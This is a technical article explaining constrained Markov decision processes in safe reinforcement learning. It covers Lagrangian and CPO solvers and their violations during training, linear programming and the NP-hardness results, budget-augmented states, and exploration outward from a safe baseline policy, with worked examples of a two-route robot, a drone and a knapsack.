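# Solving Constrained Markov Decision Processes Without Lagrangian Methods or CPO: Safe Exploration, Shielding and Their Computational Limits

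## What a constrained Markov decision process is, and what the usual solvers do not guarantee

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes decisions in steps and must earn as much reward as it can while keeping one or more costs below set limits. The agent may be a car that should arrive quickly without hitting anything, or a program that sets drug doses and must keep them below a toxic level. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, and his formulation is now the dominant one in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety requirements.

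The usual solvers are Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Lagrangian methods turn the cost into a penalty on the reward, while CPO restricts how far each update may move the agent's behaviour. Both are general, but both can break the cost limit while the agent is still learning. Several alternatives aim for stronger guarantees: linear programming, exploration that starts from something known to be safe, shields that block unsafe actions, and safety filters for continuous control. They have a reputation for being computationally intensive or working only in special domains.

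### The model and a small example

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s' | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always picks one action. The return of a policy is the discounted reward it earns on average:

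J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ]

A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a), for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected cost J_c(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. A problem with several costs has a limit for each. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, recall a result of Altman's that matters for everything below: in a finite CMDP some optimal policy ignores the time step, but it may have to choose its actions partly at random. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state can miss the optimum.

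Suppose a robot must choose between two routes. The short route earns an expected reward of 10 and ends in a crash with probability 0.1, while the long route earns 6 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. The risk limit ν, the highest permitted probability of ever reaching a bad state, is 0.05. The short route exceeds this limit, and the long route uses only a fifth of it. The best policy chooses randomly between the two routes, and linear programming finds the exact probabilities.

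### Four kinds of constraint

"Keep the cost below a limit" can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations, but this section needs only four kinds. The last column of the table applies each kind to the robot. The bad state is a crash, each crash has a cost of 1, there is no discounting, and every limit is 0.05.

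| Constraint | Condition | Which policies the robot may use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d | The long route, or a mix with enough long trips |
| Probability of ever reaching a bad state | P(some s_t is bad) ≤ ν | The same |
| Budget never exceeded on any run | P( Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d ) = 1 | None |
| Limit at every step | P( c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ ) = 1 for every t | None |

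The two constraints that must hold with certainty rule out both routes, because even the long one sometimes ends in a crash. Such cases are common, which is why researchers work with probabilities. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines the minimal risk V_min(s) as the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. For the robot it is 0.01. A safe policy exists only if the risk limit is at least that high, so no algorithm can find one for a limit of 0.005.

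In the robot's case, expected cost equals crash probability because a trip contains at most one crash. In general, the two can differ. Suppose each step in a bad state has a cost of 1, without discounting. The probability of ever entering a bad state is then at most the expected number of steps spent in one, so a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost also caps the probability at 0.05. Wachi and colleagues report that control engineers use this inequality as a cautious substitute for the probability constraint, which is hard to handle directly. The substitute can reject a policy that meets the probability limit. A vehicle that gets stuck in mud on one trip in twenty, for twenty steps each time, meets a probability limit of 0.05 but has an expected cost of 1, twenty times that limit.

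Discounting has the opposite effect, because later crashes count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a crash. A policy that crashes at that step on one trip in ten has an expected discounted cost of about 0.037, which meets a limit of 0.05 even though the true crash probability is twice that limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the probability constraint, but the two formulations are not equivalent. Averaging safety over time creates a similar gap. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the requirement of staying safe throughout a run with one on the average probability of being safe at each step, and shows that the average condition is necessary but not sufficient for the original one. For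 example, an agent that is in danger for exactly one step of every 100-step run is safe 99 per cent of the time but has no fully safe runs.

A budget on every run is stricter than the same limit on the expected cost, because a total that never exceeds d cannot exceed d on average, while individual runs can exceed d even when the average does not. For example, a drone with 100 units of battery that needs 80 on half its flights and 110 on the other half needs 95 on average, but runs out on half its flights. To respect a budget, the agent generally has to know how much of it is left, so Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, add the remaining budget to the state for tasks of this type. They distinguish these from tasks in which no violation is acceptable, such as crossing a room with lava on the floor, where the state does not need this addition.

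Kushwaha and colleagues rank the limit at every step as the strictest constraint. This is correct when the limit is zero, because a policy that satisfies it also satisfies the other three. The ranking no longer holds when the limit is positive. A cap of 3 units per step over 50 steps allows a total of 150, which would exhaust the drone's battery, while a total budget of 100 units allows the drone to use all 100 in one step, which may burn out the motor. Whether a proof about one kind of constraint applies to another therefore depends on how the costs, the discount and the limits relate.

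The constraint may apply only to the final policy or to every policy the agent tries during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers the second case, where the constraint must hold with probability 1 even during training, and cites planetary exploration and healthcare as motivating applications. Violations during training are harmless in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but on a physical robot they are real crashes.

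### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one, in which the agent maximises r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a), the reward minus the cost weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Choosing λ by hand is delicate. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. With λ fixed at 1, the robot maximised reward but incurred very high costs. With λ fixed at 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

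Lagrangian methods therefore learn the price along with the policy. After each round of training they apply the update

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

For the robot with two routes, the short route is worth 10 − 0.1λ and the long route 6 − 0.01λ, so they are equal at λ = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4. At λ = 44 the short route is worth more (5.60 against 5.56), but at λ = 45 the long route is (5.55 against 5.50). Raising the multiplier by about two per cent therefore lowers the crash probability from 0.1 to 0.01, and no multiplier makes the agent prefer a mix of the two routes. At the value where the routes are equal, every mix is equally good, including those that break the limit.

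Suppose we now update the multiplier after each round, starting at 44 with a learning rate of α = 10. The robot takes the short route, its crash probability exceeds the limit by 0.05, and the multiplier rises to 44.5. The robot then switches to the long route, where its crash probability is 0.04 below the limit, so the multiplier drops to 44.1 and the robot returns to the short route. It keeps switching indefinitely. Over many rounds the crash probability averages 0.05, which is the limit, but in a little under half of the rounds the robot follows a policy with twice the permitted risk. A smaller learning rate makes the multiplier swing less but doesn't change that fraction.

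A neural network policy changes gradually instead of jumping between two routes, but it also oscillates, for a related reason. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observe that the multiplier adds up past violations, which is a form of integral control. The multiplier is still low when the cost first exceeds the limit, and by the time it has grown enough to bring the cost back down, it is too high and the cost undershoots. Convergence proofs typically require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training can pass through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Stooke and colleagues add terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change. These terms damp the oscillation and sharply reduce violations in Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated navigation tasks, but there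 is no accompanying proof that any particular policy during training is safe.

Theoretical work on Lagrangian methods often has the same weakness as the two-route example. A regret bound limits the total error that a learner accumulates over all its episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) criticises earlier bounds that let episodes well under the limit cancel out episodes over it, even though a safe episode does not undo the harm of an unsafe one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) closes part of this gap with a regularised method whose latest policy converges, so a user need not average over the whole history. The convergence proof assumes that each policy's value is known exactly, and it does not rule out unsafe policies early in learning.

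### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO was a direct attempt to keep every policy within the limit. In each round, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted gain in reward among those whose predicted cost is below d and which lie inside a "trust region" around the old policy. A policy is inside this region if its average distance from the old policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most δ. The new policy must stay close to the old one because the predictions use only data from the old policy.

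Achiam and colleagues do prove that an idealised version of the update never breaks the limit, provided that the first policy is already safe. The penalties in it are so steep for discount factors near 1 that the steps become very small. The practical algorithm takes larger steps, and for these the guarantee weakens to

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε measures how much the new policy can raise the expected cost in the worst state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accurately describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation, but the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is as small as 0.001, the permitted excess is 1.4, and a limit of 0.05 on a crash probability means nothing.

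The implementation further approximates the objective and the cost with linear estimates, computes these from a sample of runs, and checks the result against the same sample. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a bad step can exceed the limit, and they include a recovery step that only reduces cost. For the two-route robot, sampling error alone can hide a violation. If its true crash probability is 0.065 and it estimates this from batches of 200 trips, about one batch in four will contain ten crashes or fewer and appear to meet the limit of 0.05. Collecting the sample also causes crashes, since even a robot exactly at the limit crashes ten times per batch on average.

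Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian baseline exceeded it. In the circle task, the baseline behaved acceptably until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th round, and then the cost spiked. Stooke and colleagues, including Achiam, later reported that the simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in Safety Gym. Sun and colleagues cite the same benchmark as showing that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the constraint. None of these results establishes a guarantee for either method.

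Mestres and colleagues (2026) find that Lagrangian methods and CPO still generally do not ensure safety throughout learning. Their own policy-gradient method comes closer. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by at most a small margin, which depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. However, the proof requires large samples. By its formula, estimating a crash probability to within 0.01, with 99 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, takes roughly 250,000 runs per update, and the number needed to estimate the gradient grows with the number of policy parameters. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with a practical version of the method, which they acknowledge does not meet all the theory's assumptions.

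### What an alternative may demand

A stronger guarantee requires something that trial and error does not supply. This is most often a model, meaning the transition probabilities, or at least those that determine whether the agent reaches a bad state. A shield, for example, cannot block an unsafe action without a model of where that action can lead. Other methods start from a safe seed, which is a policy or set of states known to be safe before learning begins, and expand from there. The long route would serve as a seed for the two-route robot, but a seed may be hard to find for a newly built walking robot.

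Some methods also need a formal specification, which is a statement of what counts as unsafe that is precise enough for an algorithm to check, such as "never enter the loading bay unless the gate is open". This is easy to write for a grid of cells but hard for a camera image. The last requirement is computation, and the amount depends heavily on how the problem is represented. Linear programming uses one variable per state-action pair. A machine with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states and therefore needs at least that many variables.

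## Solving a fully known problem: linear programming and the constraints that make it hard

When an engineer knows every transition probability, reward and cost of a CMDP, the best policy can be computed without trial and error. If the limit is on expected cost, a linear program finds that policy exactly. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software finds its global optimum. Two modest changes each make the exact problem NP-hard: forbidding the policy from choosing at random, and requiring every run to stay within the budget. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

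### From policies to visit frequencies

The obvious variables for such a program would be the action probabilities π(a | s), but they do not work. The chance of being in a given state at step 10 depends on the product of all the choices before it, so the return is not a weighted sum of these probabilities. Altman's theory uses the occupancy measure instead, which is the discounted expected frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

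x(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Each visit to a pair earns r(s, a), so the return is the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all pairs, and the expected cost is the same sum with c in place of r. Both are linear in x.

Not every list of non-negative numbers describes a possible behaviour, because an agent can visit a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, the visits must satisfy a flow equation for every state s:

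Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ · Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s', a') · x(s', a')

The left side counts the visits to s. The right side adds the starts in s to the arrivals from all states, which are discounted by γ because they come one step later. For example, a robot starts at a door and can either wait, which leaves it there, or go, which ends its task. With γ = 0.9 and an even chance of either action, its visits X to the door satisfy X = 1 + 0.9 · X/2, so X is about 1.82, split equally between waiting and going.

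Kushwaha and colleagues set out the resulting program, which in this notation is to

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ d, the flow equation for every state, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

They multiply x by an extra factor of 1 − γ, which turns it into a probability distribution. The limit d must then be multiplied by the same factor, but their cost constraint omits this. With γ = 0.99, a linear program that copies their constraint would permit a hundred times the intended cost.

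Any solution turns back into a policy by division:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_a' x(s, a')

The denominator is zero in any state the agent never visits, and the choice of action there makes no difference. The program has one variable per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per cost. A warehouse grid of 10,000 cells with four moves in each gives 40,000 variables and 10,000 equations, a routine size for modern solvers.

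### The two-route robot, solved

The two-route robot makes a single decision, so its program has only two variables, and the occupancy measure is simply the probability of each route:

maximise 10 · x_short + 6 · x_long

subject to x_short + x_long = 1 and 0.1 · x_short + 0.01 · x_long ≤ 0.05.

Substituting 1 − x_short for x_long in the risk constraint gives 0.01 + 0.09 · x_short ≤ 0.05, so the robot may take the short route with probability at most 0.04/0.09 = 4/9. The expected reward rises with x_short, so the optimum is x_short = 4/9, which earns 10 · 4/9 + 6 · 5/9 ≈ 7.78. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the long route and earns 6.

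Randomising helps because a deterministic robot has a risk of either 0.01 or 0.1, and the limit lies between them. The long route alone uses only a fifth of the permitted risk, and mixing the two routes uses the rest to gain reward. The multiplier of 44.4, at which the Lagrangian method could not choose between the routes, is the rate at which the best reward rises with the risk limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.444. The Lagrangian method finds this multiplier but not the mix, whereas a linear programming solver returns both.

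An optimal policy needs very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. This follows from the linear program, which always has an optimum at a corner of the feasible region. A corner has at most as many non-zero variables as there are constraints, which here means one for each state plus M. Each state the agent visits needs at least one action, which leaves at most M extra actions. With a single cost limit, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, even in a model with a million states.

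Some applications cannot accept even this much randomness. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are easier to predict, implement and coordinate among several agents. Randomizing can also spread risk unevenly across trips. The robot's crash probability averages 0.05 over all trips, but on four trips in nine it is 0.1, twice the limit.

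The linear program also assumes that reward and cost share a discount factor. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when reward is discounted and risk is not, the best policy may need memory. Suppose an agent can, at each step, do nothing or take a gamble that earns 1 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. A policy that depends only on the current state and gambles with any positive probability will eventually crash with certainty. To meet a risk limit of 0.05, such a policy must never gamble, so it earns nothing. A policy that gambles five times and then stops has a crash probability of 0.049 and, with γ = 0.99, earns about 4.8. To follow it, the agent must count its gambles, so the state has to include that count.

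### Why a polynomial-time method can still be too slow

Algorithms such as Karmarkar's, from 1984, solve linear programs in polynomial time, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call linear programming inefficient in practice for computing the minimal risk V_min. They report that the best current tools use value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors.

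Part of the explanation is that the running time is polynomial in the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation. The machine with ten sensors had ten billion (10^10) states. With twenty sensors it would have 10^20, and no computer could store the linear program.

The work per state matters too. A model with a million states, ten actions and five possible successors for each action gives a linear program with ten million variables and about sixty million non-zero coefficients. The program fits in memory, but a typical solver must repeatedly solve systems of a million linked equations. One sweep of value iteration takes only about fifty million multiplications. With γ = 0.99, the error shrinks by at least one per cent per sweep, so around 460 sweeps reduce it a hundredfold.

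Value iteration ignores the cost limit. With one constraint, a planner can instead run it on the penalised reward r − λ · c for different values of λ until it finds one policy just below the limit and another just above it, then mix the two as the robot mixes its routes. This is the Lagrangian method, but because the model is known, the search tries unsafe policies only inside the computer.

The accuracy of the optimum depends on the accuracy of the transition probabilities used to compute it. Algorithms that must estimate these probabilities from experience can still solve a linear program at each stage, as the next section describes.

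### Forbidding random choices

The two-route robot has only two deterministic policies, so a planner can compare them directly, but a model with 100 states and two actions in each has 2^100, too many to compare one by one. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy under constraints is NP-hard. His proof embeds in a CMDP the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node exactly once.

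Eshragh, Filar and colleagues (2018), in *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures*, set out the construction. They fix the number of visits to one node by an equation, but a single cost limit works just as well. Each node becomes a state, and each arc becomes an action that leads with certainty to the node at its end. The agent starts at node 1, and every visit there earns a reward of 1 and also has a cost of 1. A deterministic policy that depends only on the present state must end up in a loop. If the loop brings the agent back to node 1 every k steps, the discounted number of visits to node 1 is

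1 + γ^k + γ^(2k) + … = 1/(1 − γ^k),

and if the agent never returns, it is 1. Now set the cost limit at 1/(1 − γ^n), where n is the number of nodes. Any loop through node 1 with fewer than n steps returns too soon and breaks the limit. If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the best deterministic policy therefore earns exactly 1/(1 − γ^n), and otherwise no deterministic policy within the limit earns more than 1. An algorithm that could always find the best policy quickly would also settle quickly whether the cycle exists.

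The argument fails once the agent may randomise. Eshragh and colleagues give a five-node network in which the round trip is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1. The linear program has another corner that meets the same equations. At this corner, the agent goes from node 1 to node 4 with probability γ² and returns through node 5 after three steps. Otherwise, it goes to node 2 and alternates between nodes 2 and 3 for ever. With γ = 0.9, the probability of taking the short loop is 0.81. The early returns offset the chance of never returning, so the discounted number of visits to node 1 is 2.44, the same as on the full round trip. At such a corner, the agent always randomises at exactly one node, which matches the rule of one extra action per constraint.

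Searching the corners for a round trip is not promising. *Feasible bases for a polytope related to the Hamilton cycle problem* (Kalinowski and Mohammadian, 2019) describes earlier work on random networks, which found that round trips make up an exponentially small share of the candidates. The paper also notes that the Hamiltonian cycle problem remains hard for directed networks of maximum degree two, so two actions per state are enough to make the constrained problem hard.

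*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a similar return-time argument for models in which the planner knows only a set containing the true transition probabilities. In these models, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard if the set links the probabilities in different states.

### Budgets that no run may exceed

A strict budget is hard for a different reason. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime constraints, under which the running total of the costs must stay within a budget B at every step of every run:

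P( c_1 + … + c_t ≤ B for every t ) = 1

If no cost is negative, keeping the running total within the budget at every step is the same as keeping the final total within it. The two conditions differ when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because the final total can be within the budget even if the car would have run out of fuel on the way.

The hardness proof needs only one state and two actions. It uses the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items that a rucksack can hold. At step i the agent either takes item i, which earns the item's value and uses up budget equal to its weight, or skips it. The total budget is the capacity of the rucksack. A deterministic policy is a choice of items, so the best policy within the budget is the best packing, which is NP-hard to find. Randomising does not help, because every packing with positive probability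 must fit, and the agent does at least as well by always choosing the most valuable of them.

Suppose the rucksack holds 10 kg, and the hiker can choose from a tent (6 kg, value 9), a stove (5 kg, value 6) and a camera (5 kg, value 6). The best choice is the stove and the camera, with a total value of 12. If the weight only had to be 10 kg on average, the linear programming solution would be to pack the tent every time and add the stove with probability 0.8. The average value would rise to 13.8, but the rucksack would weigh 11 kg four times out of five.

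With two anytime budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard, so approximating the best one is too. In the rucksack example, the first budget caps the total weight at B. The second starts at zero, gains the weight of each item the agent takes, and loses B at the last step, so the items must weigh at least B. To respect both budgets, the agent must find a set of items that weighs exactly B, which is an NP-hard problem.

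### Adding the spent budget to the state

These results concern the worst case. Knapsack problems are easy when the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, and McMahan and Zhu use the same fact for CMDPs. The best action can depend on how much of the budget the agent has spent, but not on what, so they add the running total to the state. Their algorithm starts from the initial state with a total of zero and lists every pair of state and total that the agent can reach through actions that cannot overspend at the next step. The pairs form an unconstrained MDP, which any standard method can solve. Some pairs are dead ends, where every available action might break the budget. The solver gives them a value of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids them whenever possible.

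If every manoeuvre uses a whole number of battery units, the drone with 100 units has 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100, so each location becomes 101 states. A second budget, such as one for noise over a residential area, multiplies the number of states by its own number of levels. Fractional amounts can produce far more totals, because nearly every sequence of actions may lead to a different one. A knapsack problem with 15 items can have 2^15 = 32,768 totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Each further step can double the number of totals.

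Rounding keeps it down. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of some unit ℓ, so the recorded total falls behind the true one by at most ℓ per step. Over H steps, the agent can overspend by at most H · ℓ. Keeping this below ε requires ℓ = ε/H, and with d budgets and a largest cost of c_max per step the number of budget levels is then at most

(H · c_max/ℓ + 2)^d = (H² · c_max/ε + 2)^d.

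For a flight of 50 steps that use up to 4 units each, with a tolerated excess of 1 unit, the formula gives 10,002 levels for a single budget. The table shows the resulting number of states for a drone with 10,000 possible locations, if every budget has the same number of levels.

| Number of budgets | Whole-number costs (101 levels each) | Rounded fractional costs (10,002 levels each) |
|---|---|---|
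| 1 | 1.01 million | 100 million |
| 2 | 102 million | 1 trillion |
| 3 | 10.3 billion | 10 quadrillion |

A fixed flight length of 50 steps multiplies all these numbers by 50, because the best action also depends on how many steps remain. The figures for rounded costs are upper bounds, and many of the listed pairs may be unreachable in a given model.

The rounded method takes polynomial time if the number of budgets is fixed and the largest cost is not enormously larger than the budget. Rounding costs down makes the agent underestimate its spending, so its policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that never overspends. To rule out overspending, a planner can run the method with a budget of B − ε, but even a slight cut in the budget can sharply lower the best achievable reward. For example, at a capacity of 9.99 kg the stove and the camera no longer fit together, and the best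 value falls from 12 to 9.

In McMahan and Zhu's experiments on random knapsack-like problems, such losses were small, and the strict version earned nearly as much as the one that may overspend. When allowed to exceed the budget by ten per cent, their method took two seconds on problems with a horizon of 100 steps. All these problems have only one state, so the experiments test long horizons but not large models.

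### Approximations that keep the limit

Slightly exceeding a limit may be acceptable for a fuel reserve but not for a toxic dose. McMahan's 2024 algorithm allows error in the reward instead, finding a deterministic policy that respects the limit exactly and earns at most ε less than the best such policy. It handles a single limit, which may apply to the expected cost, the total cost of every run, or the running total at every step.

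The algorithm reverses the problem by minimizing cost while requiring a reward of at least v. This demand v becomes part of the state. When the planner chooses an action, it also sets a new demand for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new demands is at least v.

Suppose the two-route robot passes a traffic light on its way to the junction, and the light is green four times in nine. The planner starts with a demand of 7.78 and sets a demand of 10 after a green light and 6 after a red one, so the expected demand is still 7.78. The robot therefore takes the short route after green and the long route after red. Because the light supplies the randomness, the robot gets the same expected reward and risk as the optimal random policy without choosing at random itself.

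Such a policy needs memory because the robot's action at the junction depends on what the light was earlier. Feinberg's proof concerns policies that depend only on the current state, so McMahan's algorithm does not solve Feinberg's problem.

When many states can come next, setting their demands is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm goes through the possible next states one at a time and rounds the partial sums, like good approximation methods for knapsack problems. It also rounds the demands down. Meeting a lower demand never incurs a higher cost, so the rounding never breaks the cost limit.

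The guarantee has conditions. The size of the rewards may grow only polynomially with the size of the model. For an error measured as a percentage of the best reward, the rewards must not be negative. McMahan argues that these conditions on the rewards are unavoidable in the worst case. The method also extends to discounted problems that have no final step. For a task of H steps, the time bound is proportional to

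H^7 · S^5 · A · r_max³ / ε³,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and r_max is the largest reward. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, this comes to 4 × 10^20 operations, or more than 12,000 years at a billion per second. The bound ignores constant factors and describes the worst case, and McMahan mentions a faster variant. Even so, the result mainly shows that the problem is tractable in principle.

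The 2024 algorithm cannot handle several limits at once, or a limit on the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget, such as a 5 per cent risk of running out of fuel. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers both cases by relaxing the limits slightly. For a broad class of constraints that can be evaluated recursively, its method finds in polynomial time a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the limits by at most ε. A limit on the probability of entering a bad state is easier to handle. If neither reward nor cost is discounted, a linear program can enforce it by charging a cost of 1 on entry and ending the run there.

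McMahan lists four settings where nobody had previously proved polynomial-time approximation possible: limits on a probability, deterministic policies with several limits on expected costs, combinations of different kinds of constraint, and models with continuous states. McMahan's lay summary gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel and must keep its average CO2 emissions below a limit and its risk of wear and tear low. Matching lower bounds show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more in general unless P = NP.

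For a safety engineer, the drawback is that the error can put the policy over the safety limit. With a limit of 0.05 on the expected number of crashes and ε = 0.01, the policy may have an expected number of 0.06. Tightening the limit to 0.04 beforehand keeps the expected number within 0.05, but the policy is then only guaranteed to match the best one under the tighter limit, and there may be no policy that meets it.

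### Learning with a budget in the state

An agent that learns by trial and error can also track its budget without a model, because it observes each cost as it occurs. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) builds on this by adding the constraint to the state and reshaping the reward so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding its budget ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented"). Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the resulting unconstrained MDP.

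If the costs are discounted, the remaining budget z follows the rule

z ← (z − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs, which lets the same budget cover more of them. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 10, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step still has 10 left after each step and can continue indefinitely. A neural network can take z as a continuous input, which avoids dividing the budget into levels, but the agent still has to learn how to change its behaviour as the budget runs down. Sootla and colleagues report that the added input also lets a policy generalise to different limits.

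A finite penalty for exceeding the budget does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it. If the penalty is 100, and a manoeuvre that earns a reward of 2 breaks the budget with probability 0.01, the expected penalty is only 1, so the manoeuvre still has a positive expected value. McMahan and Zhu's method removes such an action, but this requires knowing which costs the action can incur. Sootla and colleagues claim only that their method comes closer to satisfying constraints with probability 1.

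Sun and colleagues define an early-terminated MDP, in which the agent enters a final state and receives a termination reward r_e as soon as the total cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for this MDP is also the best for the original CMDP. The theory assumes deterministic transitions, but the two-route robot crashes at random. In its case, r_e is a fixed penalty. Like a fixed Lagrangian multiplier, it can make the robot prefer one route or the other, but never the 4/9 mix.

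Early termination works best when the limit is zero, as in the room with lava, because all the lava cells then merge into one final state and there is less to learn. Sun and colleagues compare worst-case regret, the total reward a learner loses relative to the best policy. If S is the set of all states, S_c is the set of unsafe states, and no action leads out of S_c, then a learner on the original problem has at least |S|/(|S| − |S_c| + 1) times the worst-case regret of a good learner on the early-terminated one. In a room of 100 cells, 40 of them lava, the ratio is 100/61, or about 1.6.

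When the budget is positive, the state must include both the remaining budget and the remaining time. Sun and colleagues avoid adding either in their experiments by treating the budget as zero. They report good results on most standard benchmarks, but this shortcut fails when the agent cannot reach its goal without incurring some cost.

Ending episodes early also limits what the agent sees. An agent that keeps stepping into lava near its starting point rarely reaches the far side of the room, so standard algorithms learn slowly. Sun and colleagues add a learned context variable that helps the policy generalise from visited states to unvisited ones. This makes training more efficient, but the episode still ends only after the agent has broken the limit, so the method would not stop a physical robot from entering the lava.

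## Learning outward from a policy known to be safe

Linear programming needs every transition probability. An agent that lacks them has to learn by acting, which may exceed the cost limit. Several algorithms avoid this by starting from a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. The agent follows the baseline at first, then departs from it only as far as its data support. With high probability, every policy it follows has an expected cost within the limit, although individual runs can still exceed it.

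In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) study a simple case where the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. Their example is a Mars rover that knows how it drives but not which terrain is hazardous. For each action in each state, their algorithm, C-UCRL, averages the observed rewards and costs and computes a margin of error that shrinks as the agent repeats the action there. It adds this margin to the average reward, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, and to the average cost, which limits how often it may do so.

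Suppose the two-route robot uses the long route as its baseline and has never tried the short one. At 99 per cent confidence, their formula's cautious estimate of the long route's crash probability falls below 0.05 only after about 11,000 trips. Until then, no policy passes the test, so the robot stays on the long route and crashes on about 110 trips. After 50,000 trips, the estimate for the long route is about 0.03. The robot must still assume that the short route always ends in a crash, so it may take that route on only 2 per cent of trips. Those trips gradually lower the estimate for the short route. Once that estimate reaches 0.2, the permitted share is about 12 per cent, and the share approaches the optimal 4/9 as both estimates converge.

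### An optimistic-pessimistic algorithm, step by step

If the transition probabilities are unknown too, the agent can also be wrong about where an action leads. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, address this with an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The agent learns over K episodes of H steps each, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. It starts with a baseline policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is below the limit d. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

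1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes, separately for each step of the episode.
2. It computes a confidence radius β = √(Z/N) for each state-action pair, where N is the number of visits and Z is a logarithmic term. With high probability, every estimate is within β of its true value. Four times as many visits halve the radius.
3. It raises each cost estimate by (1 + H·S)·β, where S is the number of states. One β covers the error in the cost itself. The rest covers errors in the S transition probabilities, which may lead the agent to worse states than expected, where it can incur at most H in further costs.
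4. It raises each reward estimate by (1 + H·S)·(1 + 4H/(d − c₀))·β. This bonus is larger than the cost penalty because the penalty can make even the best safe policy look unsafe. Without a large bonus, the agent would have little reason to leave the baseline.
5. It computes the expected cost of the baseline from the raised estimates. If this is at least (d + c₀)/2, the agent follows the baseline for the whole episode.
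6. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and the agent follows that policy.

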